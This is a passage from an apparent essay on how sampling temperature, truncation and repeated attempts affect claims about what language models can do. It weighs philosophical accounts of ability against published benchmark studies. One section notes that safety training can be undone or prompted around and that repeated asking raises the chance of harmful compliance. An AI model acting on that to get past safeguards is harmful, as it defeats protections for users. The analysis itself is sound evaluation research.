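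Harding and Sharadin also argue that testing two models under identical conditions can hold one back more than the other. Suppose model X solves 70% of a test with greedy decoding and 60% at T = 1, while model Y solves 62% and 68%. X leads by eight points with greedy decoding, and Y leads by eight at T = 1. On their view, a tester who wants to know which model is more capable should compare X's 70% with Y's 68%, because each model's best conditions mask its competence least.

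### Four answers

Harding and Sharadin credit capabilities to **the scoring function**. The best reason to do so is that the same scores underlie a model's results at every setting, which explains why a model that solves a problem at T = 0.7 will usually also solve it at T = 0.71. The account also works well when a developer builds temperature into the weights. Doubling a model's output weights changes the function it computes, but whatever the new model can do at one temperature, the original can do at another. The two therefore have exactly the same capabilities under the "some conditions" definition.

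However, a decoder is needed to turn scores into answers, so any account of what a scoring function can do has to specify which decoders it may be used with. Deciding which decoders to allow is the hardest part of the view.

One could avoid choosing among decoders by crediting capabilities to **the output distribution** at T = 1. This temperature is special because the pretraining penalty for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token at T = 1. Suppose that after a certain text the next token is A 70% of the time and B otherwise. The average penalty is lowest, at 0.611, when the model gives A a probability of exactly 0.7. At T = 0.5 the same scores would give A a probability of 0.845, and the average penalty would be 0.677. So a well-trained model's probabilities at T = 1 are its best forecasts of text, and other temperatures distort them.

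Evaluators can also measure the distribution directly, without generating text, and Harding and Sharadin mention that they increasingly do. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared direct measurement with asking models for judgments about language. Direct measurement generally gave better results, and they concluded that a model's failure to answer such a prompt correctly is not conclusive evidence that it lacks the knowledge. In the earlier example, an imaginary model gave the right answer a probability of 0.4 and three wrong answers 0.2 each. Greedy decoding always failed, but anyone who compared the four probabilities would have seen that the right answer was twice as likely as each wrong one.

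This works only if the evaluator already has the candidate answers. Someone who asks a model how many ways there are to arrange some plates doesn't have 588 as a candidate and needs the model to produce it.

Forecasting text well is also different from solving problems correctly. If 40% of the written solutions to a problem are correct, a perfect forecaster sampled at T = 1 will solve it 40% of the time, even if its probabilities show clearly which solution is best. The argument from pretraining also applies only to pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the rewards depend on what the model does at the developer's chosen sampling settings, and the aim is no longer to forecast text. The case for T = 1 is therefore fairly good for a model that has only been pretrained, but weak for a reasoning model.

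On a third answer, the capability belongs to **the model together with its decoder**, since only the two together produce text. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis describes a disc that would cause him to have a sensation of yellow if he and the disc came together. One can say that the disc is disposed to influence him, that he is disposed to respond to it, or that the system made up of both has a disposition. He thought that the choice between these descriptions doesn't matter in simple cases.

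On this answer, a model can lose a capability when a provider changes a default setting, even if the model's weights stay the same. Many philosophers think that dispositions must be intrinsic, that is, depend only on what their bearer is like in itself (given the laws of nature). But a key can lose its disposition to open a certain front door if the owner changes the lock. McKitrick argues from cases like this that some dispositions are extrinsic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists weight, visibility and vulnerability among her examples. The philosopher Seungbae Park rejects both her definition and her examples. Another possible defense of the intrinsic view is that the key was only ever disposed to open locks of a certain type, and still is.

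If capabilities belong to the pair of model and decoder, then strictly speaking a test at T = 0.70 does not test the system that runs at T = 0.71. This becomes a practical problem when the weights are public, because anyone who downloads them can attach a new decoder, and the system people use may not be the one the evaluator tested. Harding and Sharadin discuss a similar case, in which a perfect filter blocks every harmful text that a model produces. The model and filter together cannot produce such texts, but the model keeps its general ability to do so, which the filter masks. An evaluator who credited capabilities only to complete systems could not express the danger of someone removing the filter.

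Finally, one could say that a model has capabilities **only relative to settings**. On this view, once we know how Qwen-2.5-3B does on the plate problem at each setting, there is no further question about whether it can really solve it. The word "can" often works this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jane, who is able to ride her bike if we ignore the fact that someone has stolen it, and unable to if we don't. The same entry quotes Fara's definition of ability, on which someone has an ability in circumstances C if she is disposed to do the thing when she tries to do it in C.

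The relative view need not imply that what a person can do depends on the speaker's interests, an idea some philosophers find implausible. Once the settings are given, the success rate is a fact about the model, and interests affect only which settings we ask about. A more serious complaint is that results at different settings don't predict the result at an untried setting. Predicting it requires some idea of what the results have in common, which means referring to the scoring function again.

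These two views are therefore closer than they look. The temperature profile, for instance, is a fact about the scoring function, and a full profile shows whether the model reliably succeeds at some temperature. Knowing only that it does is not enough to recover the profile, because a model that succeeds only at T = 0.3 and one that succeeds everywhere below 1.5 both pass the "some conditions" test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kittle distinguishes local abilities, which a person can exercise only in a narrow range of circumstances, from global ones, and treats the difference as a matter of degree. A profile shows how local or global a model's ability is with respect to temperature.

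### Decoders that do the work themselves

The concrete block example suggests a problem with requiring only that some conditions lead to success. The problem is much worse with decoders, because a decoder is a program and can do anything a program can.

A decoder could ignore the model's scores, read the question and run a calculator. With this decoder, every language model would reliably add, and so would UNIFORM. The combination passes Harding and Sharadin's test for trying, because the output changes from 57 to 58 when the tester replaces 23 with 24 and stays at 57 when the tester writes "plus" instead of the symbol. Their full definition probably still excludes this case, because the best explanation of the output doesn't involve the model. They also warn that behavior alone may not settle what explains an output, and that testers may have to look inside the model. Their example of rigged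 conditions is a prompt that gives the answer away, and they don't consider rigged decoders.

A subtler decoder uses the model but draws repeatedly until a perfect checker accepts the result. Since sampling without truncation can produce any text, this decoder will eventually solve any problem that has a solution. For UNIFORM, a two-digit sum takes 50,000 draws on average if the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and each possible sum is one of them, which a computer can do in less than a second. The same method works on the plate problem. A program that guesses whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 at random has an even chance of finding the answer, 588, within 693 guesses, provided a checker stops it when it does.

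Kenny describes a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in his life, which doesn't show that he is able to hit it. If he threw enough darts and a friend recorded only the hits, his record would look perfect. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kenny says he can pick a card that is either red or black on request, but can't pick a red card on request or a black card on request. Repeated sampling is similar. A model that answers a question correctly 5% of the time will almost certainly get it right at least once in a hundred attempts, but nobody can rely on it to do so on any particular attempt.

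An obvious limit is to ban decoders that contain information about the task. This allows temperature, top-k, top-p and min-p, which work the same way on every task, but rules out the calculator and a checker with an answer key. The limit also has to cover how settings are chosen. A program that guesses at random on a test with four options per question will score about 94% if the tester tries ten random seeds on each question and keeps the best result. If the tester has to use one seed for all of a hundred questions, even the best of a thousand seeds will score only about 39%. Choosing a temperature after seeing the answers leaks information in the same way, although usually much less of it.

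This limit seems principled, because a capability claim is about the model, and the model doesn't deserve credit for an answer that came from somewhere else. Some cases are still unclear. A programmer who asks for code often has tests for it, and a decoder that runs them and discards the programs that fail is using information about the task. It would be most accurate to say that the model can write the program when it has those tests, not that it can do so alone.

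A second possible limit, on computation, solves the problem of the checker when answers are long. If only one text of 20 tokens is right, UNIFORM would need about 10^94 draws, which no computer could make. But any particular maximum is arbitrary. There is no reason in principle to allow a hundred attempts and not a thousand, so it is better to state the number of attempts than to use it as a cut-off. It matters more whether the model needs far fewer attempts than a random guesser with the same checker. By that standard, one success in 500 attempts would mean almost nothing on the plate problem but would be an achievement if the task were to write a correct program of several pages.

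These two limits together still allow a decoder that ignores the model's scores and passes the question to a stronger language model. Such a decoder contains nothing specific to the task and need not use much more computation than the original model. To exclude it, we must also require that success depends on the model's scores. A tester can check this by giving the decoder equal scores for every token, which in effect replaces the model with UNIFORM. If the system still succeeds, the success comes from the decoder. With ordinary temperature sampling, equal scores would make performance on any hard question fall sharply.

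This requirement has the same principled justification as the ban on task information. It is also a matter of degree, because a decoder might combine scores from both models. A tester could then replace each model in turn and measure how far the success rate falls, but the two falls need not add up to the total success rate, and there may be no correct way to divide the credit. Common decoding settings don't come close to raising these difficulties, which matter more for elaborate decoders that compare many drafts or look several steps ahead.

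### Being able and being inclined

A model may be able to do something that it hardly ever does. A disposition to do something also need not be an ability. Vetter's *Are Abilities Dispositions?* gives the example of someone disposed to let implicit bias influence her judgment, which nobody would ordinarily call an ability. Harding and Sharadin define a model's capability by whether it succeeds when it tries, not by how often it tries, which they call its propensity.

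Harding and Sharadin apply this to training with human feedback, which developers use, among other things, to make models produce hate speech far less often. They argue that in most cases a trained model is still able to produce it but is less likely to try. Their reasons are that this training changes the weights relatively little, that a small amount of further training undoes it, and that users can get around it with the right prompts.

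Decoding settings can affect both how often a model attempts a task and how well it performs when it does. For example, a hypothetical model might usually refuse a certain request.

| | Low temperature | High temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Tries | 1% | 10% |
| Succeeds when it tries | 95% | 60% |
| Succeeds overall | 0.95% | 6% |

By Harding and Sharadin's definition, the low temperature brings out the capability better, because the model succeeds more reliably there when it tries at all. A tester who looked only at the last row would conclude the opposite. To measure the low-temperature figure, the tester has to run the model a hundred times to get each attempt. Harding and Sharadin also advise caution about any capability claim when the model tried on only a narrow range of questions.

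The definition has an old problem when a model never tries. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a man so horrified by red candy that he can't bring himself to choose a piece. It may be true that he would take one if he chose to, but he isn't able to take one. Similarly, a perfectly trained model might be one that would produce hate speech if it tried but could never try under any prompt. Harding and Sharadin think we would want to say that such a model had lost the ability.

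One possible repair they mention is to require that some suitable action be "practically available." For a language model, they suggest measuring availability by the total probability of the texts that would count as the action, given the input and the background conditions. A model's abilities then depend on the decoder again. Suppose a model starts to comply with a request once in a thousand runs at T = 1, always with the same unlikely first token. With top-p at 0.9, the decoder may cut that token, and the probability that the model complies drops to zero. One can reply that the action is still available under other settings, but then the model's abilities depend on which settings are allowed.

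For harmful capabilities, a low propensity offers limited protection. If a model complies with a dangerous request in only 2% of runs, a user who asks a hundred times has an 87% chance of getting at least one answer. As Harding and Sharadin note, how reliably a model must succeed before it matters depends on the capability, and for some harmful ones a single success may be enough to cause concern.

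## Experiments on single attempts

On Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model has a capability if it succeeds reliably under some conditions. An evaluator who tests a model at only one decoding setting may therefore underestimate its capabilities, and the size of the error depends on how much success rates vary between settings. In some experiments, the average success rate hardly changed between temperatures of 0 and 1, but in others, a model solved about half of its tasks at one temperature and none at a slightly higher one.

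### Exams and code in 2024

In an early study, *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Renze and Guven (2024) gave nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, 100 multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from medicine to law. Each model reasoned step by step and answered every question ten times at each temperature from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. No model's accuracy changed significantly. The overall result was the same with five kinds of prompt and on a longer exam of 1,000 questions, which they tried only with GPT-3.5. Above a temperature of 1, they tested only GPT-3.5. Its accuracy fell quickly and reached zero at about 1.6, by which point its text was incoherent.

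Renze and Guven's finding of "no significant change" is weaker evidence than it sounds, because their test, Kruskal-Wallis, treats the results at different temperatures as if they came from unrelated sets of questions. The questions were the same each time, and the big differences between easy and hard ones hide any small change due to temperature. Seven of the nine p-values were above 0.95, and a suitable test should give a p-value that high only one time in twenty when temperature has no effect. The averages looked roughly flat, with a slight decline for most models, so a large effect below T = 1 is unlikely, but the test could easily have missed a loss of two or three points.

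Two of the ten subjects in the longer exam, SAT mathematics and the analytical reasoning section of the American law school admission test, did show significant differences. In a follow-up test, accuracy on individual problems changed with temperature while the average stayed about the same, which is the cancellation described earlier.

Results on programming looked quite different. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared greedy decoding with untruncated sampling at T = 1 on seven benchmarks, with 16 to 128 answers sampled per question. The table gives success rates in percent for five of the tested models on MMLU-Redux (a corrected set of multiple-choice exam questions) and HumanEval (164 short programming tasks).

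| Model | MMLU-Redux, greedy | MMLU-Redux, sampled | HumanEval, greedy | HumanEval, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 82.6 | 82.4 | 89.6 | 84.1 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 83.2 | 82.2 | 64.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 64.4 | 61.7 | 67.7 | 48.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 47.8 | 50.7 | 58.5 | 31.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.7 | 48.4 | 37.8 | 25.9 |

Llama-3-8B did slightly better with sampling on the exam questions, but its success rate on the programming tasks fell by almost half. Sampling also hurt small models more than large ones. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, switching from greedy decoding to sampling cut Qwen2's success rate by 55% for the version with 0.5 billion weights, 42% for the one with 1.5 billion, and 14% for the one with 7 billion.

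Decoding also changed which model scored higher. On Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares answers to technical questions with those of a reference model, Qwen2-7B practically tied with Llama-3-8B under greedy decoding (23.7 to 23.5) but trailed it by a small but clear margin under sampling (16.1 to 18.4).

Song and colleagues also describe a GSM8K problem that Qwen2-7B answered correctly under greedy decoding but got wrong in 89% of 128 samples. Manny has paid $60 for ten karate classes, and the question is how many he can miss before each class he attends has cost more than $10. The answer is four, because he has to attend at least six. Under greedy decoding, the model wrote that each class costs 60 / 10 = 6 dollars and that Manny can therefore miss 10 − 6 = 4 classes, which subtracts a price from a number of classes. An automatic grader counts this as a success, but the correct answer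 is a coincidence of the sort that led Harding and Sharadin to reject simpler definitions of a capability. The samples probably give a better picture of what the model could do with this problem.

### Reasoning models and random seeds

Greedy decoding did better than sampling in most of these comparisons, but small reasoning models have done better with sampling. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine such models, with 1.5 or 7 billion weights, on two mathematics competitions of 30 and 40 problems (AIME 2024 and AMC 2023) and on 500 problems from MATH. They varied temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 with top-p at 0.9, then varied top-p in the same way with temperature at 0.8. Scores changed by up to 15 points with temperature and by up to 8 with top-p. The best scores came at higher temperatures and generally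 at higher values of top-p, and they recommend choosing the temperature that suits each model.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also ran each model 20 times at the same settings with different random seeds, and scores varied by 5 to 15 points from seed to seed. Scores on the two competitions, AIME and AMC, varied most, because one more solved problem adds 3.3 points on AIME and 2.5 on AMC. The team calls these figures standard deviations, but 15 points is too large to be one, because independent draws on 30 problems give a standard deviation of at most 9.1 points, and only if the model has a 50% chance on every problem. Fifteen points makes more sense as the gap between the best and worst of 20 runs, which would imply a standard deviation of about 4.

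The sweeps averaged ten runs per setting on the two competitions, which by that estimate reduces the standard deviation to about 1.3 points. By chance alone, the best and worst of eleven such averages would differ by about 4 points. The 15-point swing for temperature is much larger, so at least some of these models do depend on temperature. The 8-point swing for top-p is less convincing, especially since running one of the models on different hardware also changed its AIME score by up to 8 points. With only one run per setting, chance alone would produce a gap of about 13 points, nearly as large as the biggest temperature effect.

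Scores can still vary between runs under greedy decoding (T = 0). In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) compared temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7 for three reasoning strategies, repeating every configuration 30 times. These strategies are procedures that guide a model through a problem, often over several calls. Temperature barely changed the average score. The spread between runs was about as wide at T = 0 as at 0.7, and in several cases wider.

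An idealized model would show no spread at T = 0. Potatmitis and colleagues suggest that the variation comes from providers' servers and from random choices inside the strategies. Hochlehnert and colleagues, who ran their models on their own machines and called each one directly, found that a lower temperature made scores more repeatable. The two results are compatible, but one run may not be enough when an evaluator sets the temperature to 0 on a commercial service.

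### Repetition loops

Loops are a likely reason why low temperatures hurt small reasoning models. Holtzman and colleagues found in 2019 that decoding methods that favor highly probable text tend to produce repetition. The problem became less severe as models grew and developers improved their instruction-tuning data, but it returned with reasoning models, whose long chains of thought give them many chances to get stuck.

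In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran several open reasoning models on AIME problems, sampling 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 tokens at least 20 times. Every model looped at low temperatures, and looping decreased as the temperature rose. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers looped 76% of the time, while its 32-billion-parameter counterpart looped 37% of the time.

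Hard problems caused more loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its greedy answers to the hardest AIME problems and 13% of those to the easiest. It looped in 30% of its greedy answers overall, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose answers it learned from, looped in only 4%. This suggests that the loops come from something the smaller model failed to learn.

Pipis and colleagues use a toy task, finding a path through a graph, to explain how this could happen. Suppose that at some point the teacher takes the right next step 70% of the time and goes back to the start 30% of the time. The right step is one of five that the student can't tell apart, so the best it can do in training is to give each of them 14%, while it learns the 30% for going back correctly. Going back is then the most likely single choice, so greedy decoding returns to the start every time it reaches this point and loops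 forever. Sampling at T = 1 gets the student out of the loop 70% of the time, but it then picks the right step only one time in five.

In a similar real example, OpenThinker3-1.5B used greedy decoding on a problem about pairing letters into words. It counted the pairings correctly, then kept restating that each word is a sorted pair. When the researchers gave the text up to that point to its teacher model, also decoded greedily, the teacher didn't get stuck and made substantial progress. So greedy decoding can work from the same point if the model has learned the next step.

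They found a second cause in tasks where several steps are about equally good. A small error leads the model to give one of these steps a slightly higher probability, and the model tends to repeat the error at similar points. Greedy decoding then picks that step every time. Once a text has begun to repeat, the model also assigns a higher probability to further repetition.

Raising the temperature reduces looping without fixing its cause. At T = 1 the student models rarely looped but still wrote much longer answers than their teacher, and Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap. It can still make a real difference when measuring capability, as *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* clearly shows for models whose weights had been compressed to two bits each.

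A 2026 paper reports that a compressed Qwen3-32B solved 60.6% of problems with greedy decoding and 65.0% at a temperature of 0.6. The change from greedy decoding also reduced the share of looping answers from 28.8% to 18.0%. The smaller Qwen3-8B, compressed the same way, looped on almost every problem at both settings and solved only 16 to 17%.

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) reports that developers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models, partly to avoid loops. Two years earlier, Renze and Guven recommended T = 0 for problem solving, which was reasonable for the models they tested but would be poor advice for many reasoning models.

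### What happens above T = 1

In most recent experiments on larger models, changing the temperature between 0 and 1 had little effect on performance. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared T = 0 with T = 1 for four models of 31 to 120 billion parameters on 1,094 questions that test recall. The rate of complete recall changed by less than half a percentage point for every model, and the models' ranking stayed the same.

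Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *EVALOOOP*, used a harder programming task. A model writes a program from a description, describes the program in words, writes it again from that description, and repeats this until a program fails its tests or the model completes ten rounds. The large model Qwen3-235B sustained an average of 7.69 rounds at both T = 0 and T = 0.8, while Llama-3.1-8B's average fell from 2.64 at T = 0 to 1.25 at T = 0.8. The ranking of the 13 models hardly changed with temperature, because the weakest models lost the most.

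Above T = 1, the differences between models become much larger. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested thirteen models of up to 12 billion parameters at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, without truncation. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question, six models lost between 17 and 38 points when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, while the other seven lost at most 10. Nearly all the models kept their accuracy up to T = 1, the top of the usual default range.

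The six fragile models lost accuracy because they failed to give an answer more often. The share of their outputs that hit the length limit or never stated an answer rose by 26 to 78 points, while the share of wrong answers stayed flat or fell. La Rosa had another language model label a sample of the outputs. Among the sampled Llama-3.1-8B outputs that hit the limit, it classed every one at T = 1.3 as degenerate text and every one at 0.7 as coherent reasoning that was cut off. When Llama-3.1-8B finished an answer at 1.3, it was right about as often as under greedy decoding on the same questions. The high temperature seems to have masked the model's ability in the philosophers' sense, because removing unlikely tokens before each draw restored nearly all the lost accuracy.

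(With 50 questions per test, these figures are rough. The 95% interval for Llama-3.1-8B's 38-point loss runs from 28 to 48 points, and the first set of MMLU-Pro questions were all about business, although a second set covering all subjects also showed a much larger loss for Llama-3.1-8B than for two other models.)

Agents, which carry out a task through a long series of actions, can fail completely. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-9B try to fix real software bugs by running commands and editing files. Top-nσ, one of the truncation rules they compared, keeps only tokens whose scores lie within n standard deviations of the highest score. The table shows how many of 50 bugs the agent fixed.

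| Truncation | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 0% |
| Top-p 0.9 | 46% | 0% |
| Min-p 0.1 | 46% | 48% |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 52% | 52% |

None of the differences at T = 1 is significant. At T = 1.5, the agent is either unaffected or useless, depending on the truncation rule. Roush and colleagues explain this by counting the tokens each rule keeps. They applied temperature before truncation, and in their long-text experiments top-p at 0.9 kept a median of 2 tokens at T = 1 and about 90,000 at T = 2. A badly chosen token can ruin a command, which can end the whole attempt.

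Top-nσ keeps the same tokens at every temperature, because dividing the scores by T scales their standard deviation and their distance from the top score by the same factor. It kept a median of one token, so at most steps the agent decoded greedily at any temperature. Its flat results are therefore not evidence that the model itself tolerates high temperatures. Applying temperature after truncation, as llama-server does by default, also stopped the collapse under min-p and some other rules.

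### Drawing random numbers

In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) describe a task that models failed under every decoding setting they tried. They asked models to draw a number at random, for example a whole number from 0 to 9 with equal probability, and repeated the request 1,024 times in separate conversations. The models could describe the distribution correctly, but their draws didn't follow it and strongly favored certain numbers, such as 7 and 42.

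They then tested Qwen3 models at temperatures from 0 to 2, top-p from 0.1 to 1 and top-k from 10 to no limit, changing one setting at a time. At every setting, the draws failed a standard statistical test by a wide margin. Higher temperatures brought the draws somewhat closer to the target, so they raised the temperature to 10. The draws still failed the test, and the model more often failed to give its answer in the required format.

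When Qwen3-8B had to answer without a chain of thought, it gave one digit a probability of 66% and several others less than 0.01%. The temperature would have to be above 90 to bring the probabilities of the most likely digit and one of these others within 10% of each other, and at that temperature tens of thousands of tokens that aren't digits would be almost as likely as the digits. A decoder that first removed everything except the ten digits could use such a temperature without producing other tokens, but it would contain information about the task, and most of the result would be due to the decoder.

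Post-training seems to be largely responsible for these uneven probabilities. Before it, the same model gave every digit a probability between 5% and 14%. Similar unevenness may also explain some of the die rolls that Ippolito and colleagues never got from ChatGPT.

When Gu and colleagues put all the previous draws into the prompt, Gemini-2.5-Pro's draws from 0 to 9 became reasonably even. An evaluator who varied only the decoding settings would have concluded too early that the models can't do the task under any conditions.

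### Why some results are flat and others steep

Much of the disagreement comes from testing different temperature ranges. Results showing little effect mostly come from temperatures up to 1, and the steepest losses from temperatures above 1. But the range can't explain all of the disagreement, because Song and colleagues found large losses at a temperature of 1, and small reasoning models can do worse at 0 than at 0.8.

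**Output length** matters because errors accumulate. Suppose that each token has a 0.1% chance of introducing an error from which the model can't recover. An answer of 212 tokens, the median on GSM8K in La Rosa's experiment, would then avoid such errors 81% of the time, and one of 398 tokens, the median on MMLU-Pro, 67% of the time. This is consistent with La Rosa's finding that, as the temperature was raised to 2, each of three models collapsed earlier on MMLU-Pro than on GSM8K. A chain of thought of 10,000 tokens would avoid such errors less than once in 20,000 attempts. Reasoning models write chains of that length successfully at T = 0.6 or even 1, so either their chance of a fatal error per token must be far lower or they must be able to recover from most errors.

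Long inputs also make models more sensitive to temperature. Roush and colleagues hid facts in novels and asked models to retrieve them. At T = 1.5 with top-p, retrieval got worse as the texts grew longer. At a million tokens, the models found 59% of the facts with top-p, compared with 75% with top-nσ. Longer texts made the models less certain of the first token of the answer, so temperature had a larger effect on which token was sampled.

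Song and colleagues attribute the stability of multiple-choice scores to the answer format, because there are few possible answers and a model can reach the right one by many routes. A program, by contrast, has to be right in every detail. However, the biggest losses in La Rosa's results were on a multiple-choice test. A short list of options keeps scores stable only if the model's reasoning stays coherent long enough for it to choose one.

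**Training** can change a model's sensitivity to temperature even when its size and design stay the same. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B started from the same pretrained model and differ only in post-training, but Hermes lost 19 points on MMLU-Pro between T = 0.7 and 1.3, and Llama lost 38. Instruction tuning may also reduce the gain from choosing a good temperature. *A Model Can Help Itself* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on six mathematics benchmarks, both at T = 1 and at the best temperature from a sweep. At the best temperature, the five models that had only been pretrained scored 5.1 to 9.5 points higher, and the four instruction-tuned models scored 1.5 to 5.0 points higher. These scores average pass@1, pass@8 and pass@32, so the gain for single attempts could be larger or smaller.

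**Averaging** hides changes that cancel out, as it did in Renze and Guven's exams.

Noise can produce apparent effects as well as hide real ones. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy peaked at moderate temperatures. Out of 156 attempts at each setting, 49 were correct at T = 0, 50 at 0.4, 50 at 0.7 and 46 at 1. The peak is only one correct answer higher than the result at T = 0, and chance alone would typically separate two such settings by four or five percentage points. To reliably detect a real difference of two percentage points at this level of accuracy, a tester would need about 8,500 independent attempts per setting. Comparing the settings question by question can reduce that number considerably, because it removes the variation caused by some questions being harder than others.

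## Experiments on repeated attempts

Programmers who have tests for the code they want can ask a model for a hundred programs and keep one that passes. The relevant measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes. Temperature affects pass@k much more than it affected most results from single attempts.

### The Codex experiments

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that the best temperature rose with the number of attempts. They tested Codex, a series of OpenAI models with extra training on public code, on the HumanEval tasks, which they wrote for this purpose. For each task they sampled 200 programs with top-p at 0.95 and ran each program against a set of tests. For the Codex model with 679 million weights, the best temperature was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for 100. For Codex-S, which had further training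 on correct standalone functions, they used a temperature of 0 for one attempt and 1 for 100.

The largest Codex, with 12 billion weights, solved 28.8% of the tasks with one attempt, 46.8% with ten and 72.3% with 100. If its success rate had been 28.8% on every task, ten attempts would have solved 97% of them, so the tasks must have differed widely in difficulty. On three example tasks in the paper, the model's success rates were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

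These totals depend on being able to recognize a correct program. With 100 attempts per task, the largest Codex-S model solved 77.5% of tasks when the tests were used to select a program. When the program with the highest average log-probability per token was selected instead, the model solved 44.5%, not much more than the 37.7% it solved with a single attempt.

Chen and colleagues explained the higher temperature by saying that a more varied set of programs is more likely to contain a correct one. That can't be the whole explanation, because the number of attempts affects the best temperature only when tasks differ, as in the earlier example of an easy and a hard question.

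*When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (2026) gives a condition under which more attempts never favor a lower temperature. Suppose a small increase in temperature changes a question's success rate P. Its pass@k then changes by

k × (1 − P)^(k − 1) × P × (relative change in P)

Adding one more attempt multiplies this by (k + 1)/k for every question and also by 1 − P, which is 0.1 for a question with P = 0.9 and 0.99 for one with P = 0.01. Each extra attempt therefore gives hard questions more relative weight. If average pass@k has a single peak and raising the temperature helps hard questions proportionally more than easy ones (or hurts them less), the best temperature rises or stays the same as attempts are added.

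A given model and test may not meet this condition, and even when the best temperature rises, it may not reach 0.8. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022), a temperature of 0.8 lowered the pass@100 of a model with 2.7 billion weights.

The cost of choosing for the wrong number of attempts can be large. *Piloting Copilot, Codex, and StarCoder2* (2022) tried combinations of prompt and temperature on HumanEval, and the best combination for one attempt fell 16.1 points short with ten attempts and 42.7 points short with 100. (The prompts varied too, so temperature is responsible for only part of the gap.)

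### Pooling thirteen temperatures

Wu and colleagues asked whether several temperatures together can solve questions that one temperature misses. They ran four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, at 13 temperatures from 0 to 1.2. They drew 1,024 answers to each question at every temperature above zero and one answer at zero. The questions came from five sources:

- the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, with 30 problems each
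- the 134 hardest problems in a 500-problem selection from MATH
- 175 recent contest problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark
- 200 Hi-ToM puzzles about what the characters in a story believe, including what they believe about each other's beliefs.

The pooled answers solved 7.3 percentage points more of the questions than the 1,024 answers at T = 0.6, averaged over all models and benchmarks, with gains ranging from 0.8 to 18 points. Qwen3-4B's average success rate on a single attempt barely changed with temperature, much like the flat results on single attempts.

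But pooling could appear to help even if temperature made no difference, because the pooled set contains 12,289 answers per question, twelve times as many as the set it was compared with. If the model solves a question once in 1,024 attempts on average at every temperature, 1,024 answers have a 63% chance of including a correct one, while 12,289 answers will almost certainly include one.

Wu and colleagues tested whether sampling more at one temperature could match pooling answers across temperatures, but only for Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025. They drew 13,312 answers per question at T = 0.7, slightly more than the pooled total, and these solved no question that the first 1,024 had not. Pooling the temperatures solved 6.7 points more, which is evidence that temperature itself made a difference, though the gap is only two questions. The pooled answers had beaten T = 0.6 by 13.3 points, or four questions,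 so T = 0.7 alone seems to have gained two of those four.

The flat result at T = 0.7 also depends on a check of the reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Wu and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 compare the reasoning with human-written solutions whenever at most 32 of a model's 1,024 answers to an AIME question were correct, and they discarded answers with invalid reasoning. Some of the 13,312 answers had correct final numbers for additional questions, but GPT-5 rejected their reasoning.

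Wu and colleagues made this check only on AIME. Lucky answers are probably most common on Hi-ToM, where the 0.6-billion-parameter model solved 71.5% of the puzzles at T = 0.6 and the 1.7-billion-parameter model solved only 37%. They acknowledge that weaker models sometimes solve these puzzles for spurious reasons. But the average gain only falls to 6.6 points without Hi-ToM, and it is 8.8 points on AIME alone.

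They also compared Qwen3-4B with Polaris-4B, the same model with additional reinforcement learning, on AIME 2025. Polaris ran at T = 1.4 with 128 answers per question. With one answer each, Polaris was clearly ahead, and Qwen3-4B never fully caught up at any single temperature. When they pooled Qwen3-4B's answers from temperatures between 0 and 1.4, each model had solved 27 of the 30 questions, though not the same 27.

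If 128 answers were drawn at every temperature, as the design of the main experiment suggests, Qwen3-4B had about fourteen times as many attempts as Polaris. Qwen3-4B had also learned to write long chains of thought before Polaris's extra training. The tie is therefore only weak evidence on whether reinforcement learning adds capabilities.

### Zero successes in 1,024 attempts

Wu and colleagues make the stronger claim that some hard questions are "only solvable at specific temperatures." Their example is an AIME 2025 question about how many times sin(7π sin(5x)) equals zero for x between 0 and 2π. The function is zero whenever sin(5x) is a multiple of one seventh, which happens 139 times. Qwen3-4B used this reasoning in 2 of 1,024 attempts at T = 0.7. At T = 0.9 it never did, and typical attempts guessed the number from a list of approximate crossing points.

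Two successes against none is very little evidence of a difference. If the true success rate at T = 0.9 were also 2 in 1,024, the chance of seeing no success there would be

(1 − 2/1,024)^1,024 = 0.135

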